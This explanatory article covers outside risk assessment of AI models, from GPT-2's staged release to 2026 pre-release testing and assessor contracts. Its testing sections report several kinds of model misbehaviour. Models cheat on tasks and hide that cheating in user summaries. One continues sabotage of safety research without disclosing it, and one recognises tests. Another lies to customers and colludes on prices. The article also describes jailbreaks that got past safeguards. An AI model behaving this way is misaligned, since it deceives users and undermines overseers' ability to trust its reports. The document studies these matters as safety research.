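# Shared risk assessment and legal agreements in the release of AI models

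## The GPT-2 release and the idea of shared risk assessment

Distributed risk analysis is the assessment of an AI model's risks by several organisations instead of by its developer alone. The developer trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. It usually knows the model best, but it has a financial and reputational stake in the release, and it may employ nobody who knows much about possible misuses such as terrorism or election interference. Outside organisations can supply that knowledge and some independence. They need access to the model before the public has it, so the practice depends on contracts, secure technical systems and trust. OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, set out the idea for language models in 2019, when it was deciding whether and how to release its text generator GPT-2.

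### What a developer can release

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Anyone who has the file of weights and a computer large enough to run the model can use, alter or copy it.

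The main alternative to releasing a model's weights is an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send text to the model and receive text back while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to Tech Policy Press, customers of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, paid between a tenth of a cent and seven cents for about a thousand words of output and never saw the model's 175 billion parameters.

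*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release on a scale from total secrecy to total openness. Solaiman was earlier the first author of OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a period, with time for research between steps | GPT-2 |
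| Hosted | Simple use through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries to the model, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Staged release doesn't quite fit in this list, because it describes timing while the other levels describe depth of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but users could download the model released at each stage.

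The more openly a model is released, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less the developer can control it. A developer that runs an API can track users' activity, limit their rate of use and cut them off. None of this works on a downloaded model. The user can run it on a private machine, disable its content filters and send the file to somebody else, and the developer will probably never find out. Restricting the download to approved people helps only somewhat because, as Solaiman noted, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass the weights on. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps, with hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

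The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that a developer can publish withheld research later but cannot take back what it has already published. This appears to favour waiting, but she also warned that anyone who applies the principle strictly will end up paralysed, since nobody can foresee every misuse. Because publication cannot be undone, an assessment is most useful before the developer releases the weights, when its result can still change the decision.

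### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 to the public on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had trained the model on 8 million web pages solely to predict the next word. At 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, and it could write text that stayed coherent for a page or more. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical subjects. It also sometimes described physically impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

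OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The worry was largely about cost, because propagandists who already employed human writers could use a machine to produce far more text for the same money. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other groups had the skill to reproduce the work, but it wanted to keep the number that did so small at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

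In May OpenAI turned this one-off refusal into a plan with two parts. The first was staged release: it would publish a family of models from the smallest to the largest, and use the time between steps to look for harm. The small model of February had 124 million parameters. A medium one of 355 million followed in May, one of 774 million in August, and the full model of 1.5 billion on 5 November, the date of the report in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). (OpenAI at first labelled the two smaller models 117M and 345M, and older articles use those figures.)

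Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what uses it could observe or infer, how much legitimate demand there was, and what outside experts thought. In August, OpenAI added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could still change its plan to release the largest model, which made the staged release more than a delay.

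The second part was to share the larger models privately with outside researchers before releasing them to the public. OpenAI named four partners in August. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a language model. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", tests for prejudice in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts), and whether a detector built for one model would work on another. The partners worked under a legal agreement OpenAI drafted for the purpose.

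### What the partners found

The Cornell result became the best known. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three that seemed most convincing. They described the experiment in a Foreign Affairs article, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father’s Bots*. Each of 500 people read the real opening, followed by either one of the three synthetic texts or the rest of the real story. Of those who read the real story, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for one of the synthetic texts and 58% for the least convincing one.

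The 72% figure is for the best of three continuations left after the researchers discarded 17 of 20, and a journalist had written the opening. Kreps and McCain defended the selection by arguing that a real propagandist would filter the output too. That seems right, but it means they measured a person working with GPT-2, not GPT-2 alone. They also used the version that was already public, not the one OpenAI was holding back. So they had good evidence that the released model could help a propagandist, but little evidence of how much more the full model would help.

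A later Cornell survey addressed that gap by comparing model sizes. People rated the credibility of the text out of 10, and OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. Credibility therefore rose by 0.65 points between the first two models but only 0.19 between the last two. In August, when OpenAI was asking whether synthetic text could fool people at all, Cornell's work had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. By November, OpenAI was asking how much the full model would add to what anyone could already download, and the new results made it more inclined to release that model.

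That second question has a weakness as a rule for release. The baseline for the comparison was the 774M model, which was public because OpenAI had released it three months earlier. A developer could justify each release by how little it differed from the last, and eventually release a model it would never have released in one step. This probably did not matter for GPT-2, but it could for a model with a dangerous ability.

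The full study, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), appeared the following year. It concluded from three experiments that people largely cannot tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones, but that reading them does little to change anyone's views on policy. In the experiment on immigration, no set of stories shifted attitudes. This considerably weakens the original fear, though propagandists may also want simply to flood a discussion, and credible stories are enough for that. The paper also indicates how independent the assessment was. Miles Brundage, the third author, worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors had their early access under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids one party to reveal the other's confidential information. Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds.

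The Middlebury researchers tested the risk more directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). They showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each. A developer needs outsiders for this sort of work because somebody has to know what real extremist writing looks like. The work also required more access than an API that only answers queries would have provided.

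OpenAI estimated in August that a usable detector of synthetic text would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but by November its best detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text. The gap is larger than it looks because people write most text. If one article in a hundred is synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, then out of 10,000 articles it will flag 95 synthetic ones and 495 human ones. About five in six flags will be false. OpenAI concluded that detectors would need help from human judgement and from metadata, meaning information about where a text came from and who posted it.

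By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Nine months of watching smaller models is weak evidence about a larger one, and a competent disinformation campaign would be hard to detect. But other groups had by then released larger language models of their own, so a mistaken release would have done less additional harm. OpenAI said that it completed the remaining stages largely to give the field one full example of the process.

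### The case against withholding

Many researchers thought the exercise was for show. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse had followed. Crootof recognised the general problem that a developer can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy it wants for commercial reasons. She proposed that developers be open about what a model can do and why they are holding it back, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. That is hard to judge without being able to run the model. Outside assessors who have used it can help here too, by saying whether the developer is overstating or understating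 the danger.

A more serious complaint was that withholding the model hurt people working on defenses. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model as a recent graduate of Brown University, told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting the text they generate. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that training a copy in a month would take about 80 graphics processors and $50,000 of rented computing, perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A government that wanted to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small research group could not. Howard had set out to make the case for release but did not endorse it in the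 end. He thought the months before others caught up gave people time to prepare, much as computer security researchers warn the people affected before they publish a flaw. He said he did not know what OpenAI should have done.

The evidence on the defensive point is mixed. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples per model and setting for all four sizes, so outsiders could train detectors on the full model's output without its weights. But OpenAI later showed that detection results depended heavily on how the text was sampled, and an adversary can fine-tune a model to evade detection. Researchers need the weights to study that, and before November the University of Texas had them but most other researchers did not. Cohen's complaint therefore seems largely fair for everyone outside the four partnerships, though it supports having more partners at least as much as it supports publishing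 at once.

OpenAI defended the staged release mainly as a way to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for GPT-2, because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might be valuable as a model for later projects. Other groups did follow the precedent for a while. Crootof listed several that limited their own releases in 2019, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with their text generator Grover.

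GPT-2 now looks harmless. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a model of its class for about $20 by 2024. The risks at stake are now much more serious than fake news and spam. Developers and assessors test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and how they behave when acting on their own.

### Three recommendations, and three weaknesses

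OpenAI published its lessons in a technical report alongside the 774M model in August, and revised the report in November. OpenAI recommended that the field build frameworks for weighing trade-offs, infrastructure for distributed risk analysis, and communication channels between organisations.

The need for frameworks came from OpenAI's experience. Its staff had found it difficult to weigh benefits against harms before publication, and in May they listed factors to consider without indicating how much each should count. In June the company began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups. That autumn Crootof offered a longer list, which included who would suffer the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the victims would learn of it, and what good the world would forgo if the research stayed private.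 Such lists keep people from overlooking factors, but they do not settle how to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one, or who should do the weighing, a question Crootof also raised.

OpenAI's second recommendation called for infrastructure, meaning the legal and technical means for outsiders to examine a model before its release without the developer in effect releasing it to them. OpenAI published its own agreement as a template for others and identified three shortcomings in how it had shared GPT-2.

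The agreements were hard to scale because each one took detailed negotiation. That was manageable for four partners and one model, but would not be for dozens of partners and a new model every few months. OpenAI suggested that organisations might instead vet a researcher once and then give that person access to several models on the same terms.

Adding partners would address the shortage of assessors, but it would also make a leak more likely, at least as long as sharing a model means sending its weights. Any partner could leak the weights or have them stolen by a hacker, and one leak is enough to end a staged release. If each partner had, say, a 2% chance of losing the file, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% with four partners and about 55% with forty.

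The third weakness was unfairness. Computing power was already too expensive for many researchers to work on large models, and private sharing could widen the gap if only well-connected institutions got access. OpenAI also warned of conflicts of interest where the parties have commercial dealings. Another problem arises when the developer chooses its own assessors, because an assessor that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about this one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that assessors need not fear losing it if they share unflattering results. The developer would have to give up control over early access, which OpenAI kept in 2019, and the proposal does not by itself give it a reason to do so.

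The recommendation on communication concerned how developers deal with one another. Whether it makes sense to withhold a model depends on what other developers are about to publish, but laboratories normally keep unpublished work to themselves. OpenAI spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it found the conversations awkward because they required candour about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach in another organisation or how the two should discuss unreleased research.

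## How outside testing of an unreleased model works

OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four research partners in 2019. By the summer of 2026, it was working with specialist assessors to test its GPT-5.6 models before release. METR, a non-profit, measured how well the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, could carry out long tasks by itself. SecureBio tested its abilities in biology, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, and four private organisations tried to break its safeguards. The private testers got access on 3 June, a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, and the public on 9 July.

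Most assessments follow similar steps, and any of them can go wrong. The developer and the assessor agree on a question. The developer then picks a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and gives the assessor access to it. The assessor runs its tests and reports the results. The developer fixes what it can and decides whether to release the model.

### Agreeing on the question

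OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, the assessor applies its own methods to an open question, such as whether a model can break into computer systems. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's methods and evidence instead of rerunning the experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their field and fill in a survey about how much it helped.

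OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune them to give them dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks. Testing this meant attempting the worst case on a scale that few organisations outside the large laboratories can manage, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and shared test records and details of the method with assessors over several weeks. The assessors' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

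A review like this can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers depend on the developer for the results and will struggle to find a problem the developer never looked for. METR did similar work in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). One of Anthropic's claims was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

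OpenAI used expert probing for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Biologists devised misuse scenarios, worked through them with the model, and scored how much it would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. This is more realistic than a fixed list of questions, but the biologists had to imagine what a novice would find difficult, and experts are often poor judges of that.

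The question a test is meant to answer can also be too narrow. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated vending-machine business, mainly to measure its capability, and the model achieved the best result so far. Andon also noticed that the model had colluded on prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds, which the score alone would not have shown. Anthropic reported this behaviour in the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards). The instructions had told the model to do what it takes to maximise profit, which may explain some of the behaviour.

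### Choosing the checkpoint and granting access

A developer often keeps training a model until shortly before release, so an assessor may test a version that the public never gets. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to fix problems, but later training may change the results. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and afterwards confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

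Assessors usually need access to more than the version customers will get. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, smaller programs that screen conversations and block harmful ones. If an assessor asks a protected model about dangerous viruses and it refuses, the assessor learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could reveal without them. Safeguards can fail, and anyone who gets past them can use the model's dangerous capabilities. Developers therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to answer any request, however harmful. OpenAI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's biological content filters for SecureBio. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model then scored higher than any earlier model on three of SecureBio's benchmarks.

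Assessors may also need to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, because it can reveal behaviour that the model doesn't disclose to the user. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI summarised in its system card, UK AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see whether it would cheat. The model's reasoning described some of its strategies as cheating, but its summaries for the user often played them down or left them out. In another test, UK AISI placed the model partway through a piece of safety research that somebody had already begun to sabotage. The model continued the sabotage in only about 1% of runs, but in 76% of those it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning and did not disclose it to the user.

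Testers need a different kind of access to test the safeguards themselves. UK AISI received the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would have. This access speeds up the search for weaknesses, but some of those weaknesses would be much harder to find without it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, and that the field has no common vocabulary for levels of access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers. The most access Google DeepMind gave outsiders was to a model with its filters disabled. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai went as far as providing a helpful-only or similarly unrestricted model. The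 institute listed no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the eight reported giving outsiders access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists this as an example of adequate access.

Testing also carries a risk for the assessor, because a developer that records the assessor's queries could learn the test questions and, deliberately or not, train later models on them. Anthropic runs outside evaluations without retaining the data. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that it offered to do the same on request, where technically feasible, and that it capped the number of queries assessors could send.

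### Running the tests in the time available

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The attempt largely failed because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years) is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

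METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Without a reliable independent measurement, it had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the developer, had supplied, and it was open about doing so.

More time might have helped METR repair its tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and assessors have disclosed. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives a selection. Its last row comes from OpenAI's system card.

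| Model | Release | Assessor | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
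| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private organisations | Over a month |

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most serious risks. Only the last row clearly meets that. The list leaves out developers that disclosed nothing, so it may not be typical, and some companies report longer periods. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any assessor had was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI.

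A few days may be enough for outside testers to run an existing set of tests and compare the scores with those of an older model, as UK AISI did with Claude Opus 4.6, but it is not enough to invent new tests when the old ones stop working.

### Models that recognise tests

Apollo ran into that problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning how far the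 model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

This was probably the most useful thing Apollo could have said. A report of "no egregious misalignment" would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it to mean the model had passed.

UK AISI did give findings on the same model, with caveats. It saw no sabotage of safety research in its tests. The model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. It mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, although it was better at recognising tests. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. How often a model mentions being evaluated also seems to depend heavily on the test, since Apollo had seen many such remarks and UK AISI very few. A low rate is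 therefore hard to interpret. When Apollo later found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such suspicions in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, it warned that the awareness might simply have become less visible.

To measure how much recognising a test distorts results, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Opus 4.6 that correspond to that recognition. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse. In three specific scenarios, including one about blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero. So ordinary tests may make the model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the suspicion would help in real use too. An assessor can only run this kind of experiment with access to the model's internals,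 which developers seldom give.

METR raised a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating mildly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR said it might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ordinary testing before release could not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

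### Developers testing each other's models

A developer can also let a competitor run unfamiliar tests on its models. Anthropic says that in June and early July 2025, it and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. On factual questions where a model might invent an answer, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In Anthropic's tests, o3 did best. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*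 (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, but no model from either company seemed seriously misaligned.

The comparisons are rough. OpenAI's testers had developed some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it is not surprising that Claude resisted them better. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the automated grader's mistakes. The exercise was more useful for showing each company what it had not thought to test. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

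A competitor is in some ways an ideal assessor, because it has the skill, the computing power and a motive to find faults. In a mutual exchange, though, each side knows that the other is about to publish too, which could lead both to soften their criticism. All the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

### Reporting and repairing faults

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing with two government institutes that placed more emphasis on fixing the problems found. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, improving its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers.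 UK AISI then tested again. Towards the end, it could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent after its release, though it had early access to the product. It found two new vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but with further work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. An assessor with only a few days might well have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI fixed the problem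 within one business day of CAISI's report.

These details come from OpenAI, which had an incentive to present the work as a success. UK AISI and NIST (CAISI's parent agency) confirmed the collaboration and referred readers to the companies' own accounts.

Outside testers can't always confirm that a repair worked. In spring 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

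Testers kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded in 10% of tasks, and further safeguards reduced that to zero. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI said it expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer can therefore truthfully say it has addressed every reported fault while assessors remain confident that there are more.

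Sometimes a report reaches the developer or the government but not the public. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

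### The release decision

It is hard to find a clear case in which a developer postponed a release solely because of an assessor's findings. Developers mostly respond to the findings by changing the safeguards, and then release the model.

The clearest case of an outside finding changing a model's availability came after launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false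 alarms on harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, as the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and access returned the next day.

The finding may not have justified the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that in the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to ask how much the model added to what people could already use, as OpenAI had asked about the full GPT-2. CAISI could have helped answer that question. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but that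 its work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added capability. An agreed scale would at least have given the government a reason to ask how the technique scored.

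OpenAI postponed the June launch of GPT-5.6 while US officials reviewed its cybersecurity risks, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had limited the first release to a small group at the government's request. The wider launch followed technical testing and talks with officials. A White House official then denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies."

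Developers have been more willing to delay models over their own concerns than over those of outside assessors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of cyber risks. On 30 November Anthropic postponed a new model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Timing probably explains part of the difference. A developer's staff can raise a problem while the launch date is still flexible, but an assessor that gets the model a week before launch reports problems when a delay is most disruptive.

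A developer can also exclude an assessor from testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. Two months earlier, the institute's testers had been finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours.

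## What the contract between developer and assessor contains

A private assessor can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, and a contract sets out the developer's conditions. Most of these contracts are secret, but OpenAI has twice published details of its own. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the technical report on GPT-2, summarised the agreement OpenAI had drafted for its research partners. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the assessors who test its models before release.

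Neither text is a whole contract, so a clause missing from the table below may still exist. The excerpts also seem to come from at least two contracts. In the stricter one, the assessor is a supplier that performs services for OpenAI, and in the other, it is a researcher who receives confidential information.

| Clause | GPT-2 agreement (2019) | Excerpts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Internal research on language processing, within a list of approved uses for each partner; nothing commercial | Suppliers may use confidential information only in their work for OpenAI |
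| Onward transfer | No giving the model to third parties | No disclosing confidential information to others |
| Confidentiality | No clause in the summary | Covers unreleased models and their outputs, the supplier's own results, and the terms of the contract |
| Reporting | An update every four weeks and a written report at the end | No clause in the excerpts |
| Publication | OpenAI sees the manuscript 30 days before submission and may refuse only on safety grounds | OpenAI must approve in writing, with no deadline and no list of grounds for refusal |
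| Ownership of results | Partners need permission to publish derivative works | Suppliers keep the right to use their results, or get it back under a licence, for non-commercial purposes |
| Payment | Partners pay nothing for the licence | No clause in the excerpts |
| Liability | Limited for OpenAI, unlimited for the partner | No clause in the excerpts |
| Termination | Automatic at the end of the evaluation period; earlier after 30 days' notice | No clause in the excerpts |

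### Guarding the model and guarding information

In 2019 OpenAI worried mainly about the model itself, because some partners received a copy to run themselves. The list of approved uses barred a partner from using GPT-2 for something else after obtaining it for research. But such a list makes it harder for an assessor to investigate unexpected findings. While measuring something else, Andon Labs noticed Claude Opus 4.6 fixing prices, and an assessor with a narrow list might have to ask permission before looking further.

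The ban on sharing the model addressed the risk of leaks, which grows with each additional holder of the weights. It also prevented partners from letting colleagues at other universities rerun experiments on the same model, so readers had to take the results largely on trust until OpenAI released the model.

Assessors now often query a model through an API, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, so they have no copy of it to leak. They can still reveal what the developer's next model can do, when it will launch and how it reasons, all of which would interest a competitor. This is probably why confidentiality takes up most of the 2025 excerpts. The 2019 summary has no confidentiality clause, although the Cornell researchers worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

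Under the supplier contract, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is everything the supplier creates or discovers by using it. The assessor's own findings are therefore OpenAI's confidential information from the start. The exceptions are information that is already public through no fault of the assessor, that the assessor had beforehand, or that someone else rightfully supplied. In the researcher contract, confidentiality also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will probably still be using the model that was assessed.

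To keep these promises, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. The levels apply to its funding and its relationships with laboratories as well as to model access. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it can also prevent the people working on one developer's model from consulting the colleague most likely to spot their mistake.

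Keeping the contract's own terms secret is harder to justify. It may protect OpenAI's bargaining position, since an assessor that knew what terms others had obtained could ask for the same. It also prevents readers from telling how free an assessor was to criticise. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts and letting METR state the main condition in its reports.

### Reporting and publication

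In 2019, partners' findings could still change OpenAI's next release, and their updates every four weeks made it less likely that OpenAI would learn of a danger too late. The updates also meant extra paperwork for the partners and gave OpenAI early notice of any unwelcome result.

The publication clause changed the most between the two texts. In 2019 OpenAI had 30 days to check whether a paper contained instructions for misuse. Beyond this delay, how much the clause restricted the partner depended on what counted as a safety ground, which the summary does not define. But OpenAI could not openly refuse a paper because it was embarrassing.

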